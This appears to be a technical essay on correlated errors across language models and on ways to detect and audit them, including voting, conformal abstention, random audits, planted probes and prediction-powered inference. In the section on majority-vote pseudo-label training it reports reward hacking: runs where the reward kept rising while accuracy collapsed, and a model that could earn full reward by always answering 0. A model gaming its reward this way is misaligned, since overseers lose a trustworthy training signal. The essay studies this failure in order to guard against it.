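In both sets, each model fails two questions and each pair of models fails together on one, but the co-failure rate is zero in the first set and 25% in the second. A majority vote is right on one question in the first set and three in the second, so the co-failure rate doesn't predict how well a vote will do either.

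Chen measured how often models fail the same problems, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open answers, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). This is about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models.

No multiple-choice GPQA question was missed by all 52 models, but this may be weak evidence of knowledge, because guessing alone would usually produce at least one correct answer among 52 models. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of them (13%). Five language models graded the written answers, and mistakes they shared could have affected that number.

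### How much different model families help

The results above suggest that choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of HELM, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after accounting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5. Accuracy therefore had a larger effect than company on HELM, but a smaller effect than company or architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

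Among Kohli's judges, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula above, 21 judges would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.7 at 0.34, so using different families helps there but still leaves the panel far short of 21 independent judges.

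Adding a second model helps much more when the alternative is to ask the first model again. Chen compared several answers from the best single model with one answer each from different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers and 0.42 across different models. With three answers in each vote, voting across different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average. When Chen combined three models without matching their accuracy, the vote was usually less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

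### Where shared errors come from

Models probably share some errors because they learn from much of the same text. TruthfulQA shows how stable an error can be when many people have written it down. An exam question may also have one wrong option that looks especially plausible, and models that don't know the answer will tend to choose it even if they learned from different texts.

In other cases, the question is flawed. In Ding's study, one GPQA question had B as its official answer, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models in a follow-up test chose D. The hardest Colombian questions included two about a government resolution that the models had no access to and one about a court ruling issued after their training. One question included the option "thirty percent (10%)".

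A few faulty labels can produce most of the apparent agreement between accurate models on wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of questions, make independent errors, and pick a wrong option at random out of three. They are both wrong on 0.25% of questions. If 1% of the labels are also wrong, both models will give the true answer to most of those questions and be marked wrong. When both are marked wrong, their answers will then match about 81% of the time, although their real errors are unrelated. This may partly explain why more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, so researchers should check the labels of questions that several good models fail in the same way.

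Models can also prefer an option because of its position. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions these figures are imprecise. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever it contained. This bias alone would create few shared errors, because two models that avoid D this much but choose wrong options independently would choose the same one about 36% of the time instead of 33%. A stronger preference on particular questions could have a larger effect.

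Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, can make errors more stable by concentrating probability on fewer answers. Huang and colleagues compared successive stages of one Llama 3.1 model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
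| After training on example answers | 13.2% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferred answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

After post-training, confident errors became almost 14 times as common and confident correct answers nearly four times as common, so high confidence was less reliable, though most confident answers were still right. Huang and colleagues report increases in confident errors of 10 to 35 times across five pairs of models. The exact size is uncertain because one of the paper's tables shows confident errors in Qwen3-8B rising from 50 to 1,768, and another shows a rise from 92 to 924.

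The third stage in the table rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one, without limit. The researchers also tried a version with an upper limit. After eight passes through the training data, it produced 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 without the limit. After one pass, which is closer to ordinary practice, the limit reduced confident errors by only 2%.

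### When agreement is the training reward

Some researchers now train models on unlabeled questions by using agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer serves as the label (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Answers that match this label get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

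A simplified example shows why this can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, five rounds raise that answer's probability from 60% to 98% on every question. Average accuracy rises to 69%, because the model now nearly always gives its most common answer, which is right on 70 of the questions.

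The remaining errors are much harder to find after training, because two answers to one of the 30 difficult questions now differ only 4% of the time, whereas before training they would have differed 48% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding the majority answer drives a model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether it is right or wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this process as a race between the leading answers, in which the winner can become fixed early in training.

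The rewards can be mostly right even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model gives 12 three times, 15 once, and six different wrong numbers. The vote chooses 12. Four answers then get the wrong reward, but the six other wrong ones correctly get 0. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. This effect disappears as more of the answers agree on the same wrong number. If nine of the ten answers are 12 and one is 15, every reward is wrong.

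Accuracy can collapse later in training. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on their own majority answers can improve at first and then fail as they learn to exploit the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose agreement reward approached its maximum as its accuracy fell almost to zero.

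The simple example can't explain such a large drop, since in it the model never does worse than its original majority vote on questions where the right answer is the most common one. But a model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer, such as 0, to every question.

Drawing more answers for each vote helps only when the right answer is the most likely one but sometimes loses by chance. If a wrong answer is the most likely, a larger vote selects it more reliably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. In one study cited by the review, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of 2024 AIME problems.

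Methods that stabilise training without outside information delay the collapse but can't correct a consistently wrong majority. Information from outside the vote can help even if it is unreliable. In one study, answers that passed an automatic check got more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of these answers were right, but the weighted vote still gave better results than a plain majority for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In another study, labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers selected the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

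Some of the evidence is positive. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards based on majority votes can lead to much the same training updates as verified rewards, but says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these studies are old or small. Ganesh and colleagues used models released between 2021 and 2024, Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. Chen's study and the Colombian benchmark cover much of the 2026 generation but not the strongest current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

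Ding ran a small test on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. The correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority answer was 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Opus gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. These results may not reflect the models' normal performance, because Opus was right on only 58% of the questions, while the best model in Chen's multiple-choice test was right on 85%.

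Google's benchmark of easy prompts, *Humanity's First Exam*, includes current models. Of the prompts that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fails at least once in four tries, it fails about 35% on all four. The figure is 55% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 84% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If ordinary questions show the same pattern, and the repeated wrong answers match one another, then as models improve, repeating a question will find a smaller share of their remaining errors.

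## Setting the alarm and auditing what passes

Most consistency checks produce a score, such as the number of repeated answers that disagree, and a tester has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. The tester also needs to know how many errors remain among the outputs that pass, especially since stronger models seem to repeat a larger share of their mistakes.

Before setting the alarm, it helps to measure how much correct answers vary. Suppose a check asks each question ten more times and counts how many new answers differ from the original. The tester runs it on 200 answers that people have confirmed as correct. For ten of them, at least four of the new answers differ, so an alarm set at four would flag about 5% of correct answers. For two of them, at least seven differ, so an alarm set at seven would flag about 1%. Because the 1% estimate is based on only two answers, the true rate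 could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%.

Someone had to label those 200 answers because the threshold for a language model, unlike the one for a radar, can't be looked up in a chi-square table. Repeating questions without labels shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Guaranteeing a threshold's error rates requires some labels or an assumption in their place. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, note that methods for monitoring a model without labels rely on hard-to-verify assumptions about its calibration.

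### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let F be the cost of flagging a right output and M the cost of missing a wrong one. If outputs with a given score have a probability p of being wrong, flagging them is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If a needless review costs £5 and a missed error costs £95, the tester should flag any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

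In the made-up table in the opening section, 75% of the outputs with a large violation are wrong, compared with 33% of those with a small violation and 19% of those with none. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the limit for flagging is 50%, and the tester should flag only the large violations. If a miss is three times as bad, the limit is 25%, and the tester should flag the small violations too. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, so even outputs with no violation need a review and the check no longer saves any work.

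In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They had 28 language models vote to accept or reject about 1,560 items, such as factual claims and computer programs. They used half of the items, with labels, to choose how many approvals a small committee of models should require. On the other half, requiring a simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the required number of approvals from the penalties for errors and each model's error rates lowered the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for shared errors lowered it to 50.77. The penalties and individual error rates therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement.

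### Many checks at once

A tester who adds more checks also adds false alarms. If 20 independent checks each flag 1% of correct outputs, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

If the checks aren't independent, the share can range from 1%, when they all flag the same outputs, to 20%, when no two flag the same output. *Scalable Architecture for Anomaly Detection and Visualization in Power Generating Assets* (2017) describes the same problem in power plants, where false alarms become more common as engineers add sensors.

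The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 20 checks may flag only 0.05% of correct outputs. This works whether or not the checks are independent, but it misses more errors. Suppose a check's score has a bell-shaped distribution and an error raises it by three standard deviations. Lowering the check's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% then reduces its chance of catching the error from 75% to 39%.

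The power-plant paper instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. A 10% limit allows about one false alarm for every nine real ones. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models. It combines several existing scores and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme enough after correcting for the number of scores.

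### One thousand answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Forty of these are consistent errors, which the check can't detect. It flags 54 of the other 60, along with 45 of the 900 right answers. The last column of the table shows the same check applied to a better system, with only 20 wrong answers, 40% of them consistent errors.

| | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
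|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors, all missed | 40 | 8 |
| Other errors flagged | 54 | 11 |
| Other errors missed | 6 | 1 |
| Right answers flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 55% (54 of 99) | 18% (11 of 60) |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 5.1% (46 of 901) | 1.0% (9 of 940) |

In the first case, the check roughly halves the error rate among the answers that pass, from 10% to 5.1%. Making it more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught all 60 errors it can detect, 40 of the remaining 895 answers (4.5%) would still be wrong.

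In the second case, the check is just as good, but more than four in five flags are false because there are fewer errors to find. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously. If the better system also repeats more of its mistakes, so that 16 of the 20 errors are consistent, precision falls to about 7%.

### Finding the wrong output

If the outputs in a violation all answer the same question, the tester can accept the majority answer. This works well when right answers are more common than any particular wrong one and the outputs don't share a cause of error. Suppose two thermometers show 31°C and a third shows 24°C, but the first two send their readings through the same faulty converter. The majority is wrong, and the tester has only two independent readings, which disagree.

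Related questions have different answers, so there may be no majority answer to trust. In an earlier example, a model said that a bridge opened in 1932, that its architect cut the ribbon, and that the architect died in 1930. The tester could look for the fewest changes that make the claims consistent, but changing any one of the three would be enough.

Database researchers handle such ties cautiously. They consider every minimal repair of an inconsistent database and keep only the answers that hold in all of them, as *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering* (Dixit and Kolaitis, 2019) explains. This method would discard all three claims about the bridge but keep an unrelated claim about its length.

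*BeliefBank* (2021) resolves conflicts between a model's answers using the model's confidence. Its program assigns a penalty for changing each answer, which is higher when the model was more confident. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a poodle is a dog and 60% confident that a poodle is not a mammal. Since dogs are mammals, one answer has to change, and the program changes the second because its penalty is lower. But if the model were 95% confident that a poodle is not a mammal, the program would change the first answer instead, to say that a poodle is not a dog. The researchers used labelled data to set how much weight confidence gets relative to rules such as "dogs are mammals". *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) applies the same kind of repair to a network of statements that support or contradict an answer.

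If there are many claims, the tester can first narrow them down to a minimal core, a set that conflicts as a whole but stops conflicting if any one claim is removed. One way is to leave out each claim in turn and discard it if the rest still conflict. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) gives such a core to a language model that has translated a puzzle into formal constraints. The model can then correct a bad translation or conclude that the puzzle has no solution. The second option matters because the translation needs no repair if the contradiction is in the source material.

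Outside evidence is the most reliable way to choose between repairs, and a tester can start with the claim that is easiest to verify. If a death register confirms that the architect died in 1930, either the opening date or the claim about the ribbon-cutting must be wrong. If it gives 1950, the contradiction disappears, though the opening date could still be wrong.

### What to do with a flagged output

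| Response | Suits cases where | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A wrong answer is much worse than none | Users also lose right answers |
| Ask a person | Checking is much cheaper than producing the answer | Reviewers miss some errors |
| Down-weight | Several outputs feed into one estimate | A wrong output keeps some influence |
| Log | A mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse | The wrong output still reaches the user |

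In the first 1,000-answer example, abstaining on every flag withholds 54 wrong answers and 45 right ones. If people instead review the 99 flagged answers and correct 80% of the errors among them, they fix about 43. That leaves about 57 wrong answers, 46 of which no reviewer saw.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, argues that whether review is worthwhile depends on how much work checking takes. Someone can quickly compare an invoice total with the invoice, so a tool that extracts totals can save time even if a person checks every one. But checking a legal judgement may take nearly as long as making it.

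Down-weighting is useful when some outputs provide more new evidence than others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that gives less credit to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated, so examples with only redundant support rank lower. Whatever the response, the tester should log the output, its score and the result of any review to track whether the false-alarm rate is changing.

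### Auditing a random sample

Reviewing only flagged outputs cannot show how many errors go unflagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a US food-assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases that an AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the error target if the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 did if it caught all of them. When ordinary reviews of unflagged cases continued, the numbers were 25 and 27. Keeping the ordinary reviews helped more than raising the AI's catch rate from 60% to 100%, because they could find types of error that the AI couldn't.

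To estimate the error rate among unflagged outputs, the tester labels a random sample of them. If the true rate is p, a sample of n has no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no errors in 300 outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out rarer errors takes far more labels. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 outputs with no errors. A smaller sample can easily contain no errors by chance. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench, a test of 520 prompts.

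The formula applies only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance and the outputs are independent. A tester who keeps labelling until the result looks good needs a different calculation. Ten answers based on the same faulty document are not independent, so they count as closer to one observation than to ten.

In the first 1,000-answer example, a random sample of 300 of the 901 unflagged answers would contain about 15 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 5% and a plausible range of roughly 3% to 8%. A real audit in *VersionRAG* (2025) found 2 wrong reference answers among 120, or 1.7%, with a range of 0.5% to 5.9%. Both were in the software half of the sample. The legal half had none, but because only 60 answers were checked, its true error rate could still be almost 5%.

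A tester who adds suspicious outputs to the sample shouldn't report the sample's raw error rate as the overall rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that its author marked errors in 190 of 500 translated passages, but the sample deliberately included many passages chosen to be informative. The paper warns that such figures don't estimate how common errors are in the whole collection. A tester can sample flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates, but must then weight each group's error rate by its share of all outputs.

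An audit can also estimate the chance that the next output will show a new kind of failure. A classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of outputs examined. If three kinds of failure each appeared once in 300 outputs, the chance is about 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that remains valid however often the tester looks at the results.

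### Known-answer probes

When errors are rare, a random sample may contain too few to show how well a check works. Airports have this problem because almost no bags contain a bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags so that supervisors can measure how many each screener finds. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. Companies that pay people to label data do something similar with "golden questions", as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes.

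For an AI system, the tester can plant questions with known answers or plant wrong outputs. A planted question shows whether the system answers correctly and, if not, whether the check catches the error. A planted output tests only the check. It may be easier to detect than the system's own mistakes, since an error invented by a person is unlikely to fit the system's other answers.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI that looks for mistakes in research papers. To measure precision, people reviewed all 316 issues the AI flagged in 60 papers. To measure recall, researchers inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and counted how many the AI found. The recall estimate applies to real mistakes only if they are about as hard to find as the inserted ones.

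Making probes hard enough takes work. The first set of 100 errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) was too basic to distinguish between the models. Harder errors often required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) uses probes of graded difficulty in an automated software project. The system always caught absurd ones, such as a yield of 999,999%, but at first it caught only 33% of the plausible ones, such as real events that were already over. After the developers added more checks, it caught them all. That result probably overstates how well the system would do on new probes, because the developers could see which of the old ones it had missed.

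Probes can also become recognisable. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the projected weapons look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. A language model may have seen a published test question in training, so new questions written like ordinary requests are better probes.

### A source that fails for other reasons

Another way to find consistent errors is to compare the outputs with a second source that is unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the second source contradicted 90% of the 46 wrong answers that passed the check, about 5 would remain undetected. But if half of the 46 came from a cause that affects both sources, the second source would miss those 23 and about 2 of the others, leaving 25. The number of remaining errors therefore depends mostly on what the sources have in common. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that every model agrees on one wrong answer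 the "shared-error floor".

A lidar measures distance with its own light, so it can detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark. But heavy fog can affect both sensors, and so can a mistake in the software that combines their data. Similarly, a retrieved document can correct a false claim that a model has learned, unless the document repeats that claim. Manrique and colleagues see two ways to make models more reliable on Colombian law: grounding answers in documents and improving the individual models.

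Running a program shows what it does with a given input, which agreement between models cannot establish. A test still needs a correct expected result, and a model that misunderstood the task may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. A formal proof covers every input. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the user asked for.

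### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, turn self-consistency into a rule with a guaranteed limit on wrong answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, from the same source as the future questions.
2. Answer each question at a temperature of 0, sample ten more answers at 0.9, and count how many match the first.
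3. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly if it declined whenever there were fewer matches than the threshold. Call this number w.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the permitted rate, α.

The chance that the system answers the next question and gets it wrong is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next answer being wrong. The table shows made-up results for 199 questions.

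| Matches required | Questions answered | Answered wrongly (w) | (w + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 40 | 20.5% |
| 6 | 150 | 14 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 120 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 90 | 6 | 3.5% |

For a limit of 5%, the system should require eight matches. For a limit of 2%, w can be at most 3, but the model repeated six of its wrong answers every time, so the system can meet this limit only by declining every question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't detect an error the model makes with complete confidence. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the same kind of guarantee to step-by-step reasoning, notes that a system that never answers satisfies the guarantee trivially.

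In a test on questions about people's schedules, Google's Gemini Pro had a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 labelled questions for calibration. Using the number of matches as its score, it declined 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. Using the probability of the answer's tokens, it declined 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. The two scores did about equally well on short trivia questions.

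The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among the answers users see can be higher. In the made-up table, 9 of those 120 answers are wrong, or 7.5%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about how often the answers they see are right, and derive a bound for it. They multiply the model's overall accuracy by the share of right answers it keeps, then divide by the share of questions it answers. With the numbers above, that is about 0.80 × 0.70 / 0.60, or 93%. Their proof treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when the calibration set is small. In their tests on six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given were right.

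Both methods assume that calibration and future questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A change of topic can break this assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that guarantees for filtering false claims often failed when the calibration data came from elsewhere.

A change of settings can do the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a related method that returns a set of options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On a difficult multiple-choice benchmark with eight small models, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings stayed the same. When the researchers calibrated the method at a different temperature or numerical precision, the average fell to 63.9%. In other cases, a mismatch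 did little harm or made the sets more cautious than necessary.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) avoids most of this problem when the collection is fixed. People label a random sample of it, and the method uses those labels to decide which of the model's labels to accept for the rest.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a tester wants to know only how often the system is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few labels with many automatic predictions. Let Y be 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let f be the check's prediction of Y. With N unlabelled outputs and n labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

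(average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs).

The estimated error rate is the share of outputs that the check flags, plus a correction for the check's typical mistakes, including its failure to flag consistent errors. Suppose the check flags 9.9% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. In a random sample of 300 labelled answers, it flags 11%, but only 10% are wrong. The correction subtracts this difference of 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 9.9% − 1%, or 8.9%. This is below the 10% in the labelled sample because that sample had more flags than usual, and so probably more errors than usual.

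The estimate is correct on average even if the check is poor, but a poor check may not make the estimate more precise. The margin of error depends on how often f and Y differ. The check in the first 1,000-answer example makes 91 mistakes (45 false alarms and 46 misses), almost as many as the 100 errors it is supposed to predict. With 300 labels, the 95% margin is about 3.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the 3.4 points from the labels alone. A check that made 20 mistakes per 1,000 answers, split evenly between false alarms and misses, would reduce the margin to 1.7 points, about the same as the margin from 1,200 labels without a check.

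*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by giving the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate. In the example, the best weight is about a half, which lowers the margin to 3.0 points, as much as roughly 90 extra labels would.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the original method against an earlier one and found that its intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while the earlier method's often didn't. Researchers have since applied the idea to comparisons between chatbots, where an AI judge can replace some human votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on only 68% of comparisons, so the method is meant to use its verdicts only where they are likely to match people's.

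Zhang and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to monitor models after release. A second model labels most of the outputs, and people label a few in every period. The monitor raises an alarm when a low estimate of the average error rate since release exceeds a high estimate of the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, although the inaccuracy can delay the alarm.

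The labelled outputs must be a random sample from the same period as the unlabelled ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. A tester who wants to label mostly uncertain outputs can use a method designed for that, such as *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which chooses both the outputs to label and the models that make the predictions. None of these methods works if testers label only flagged outputs, because the correction would include no information about errors in the outputs that passed.
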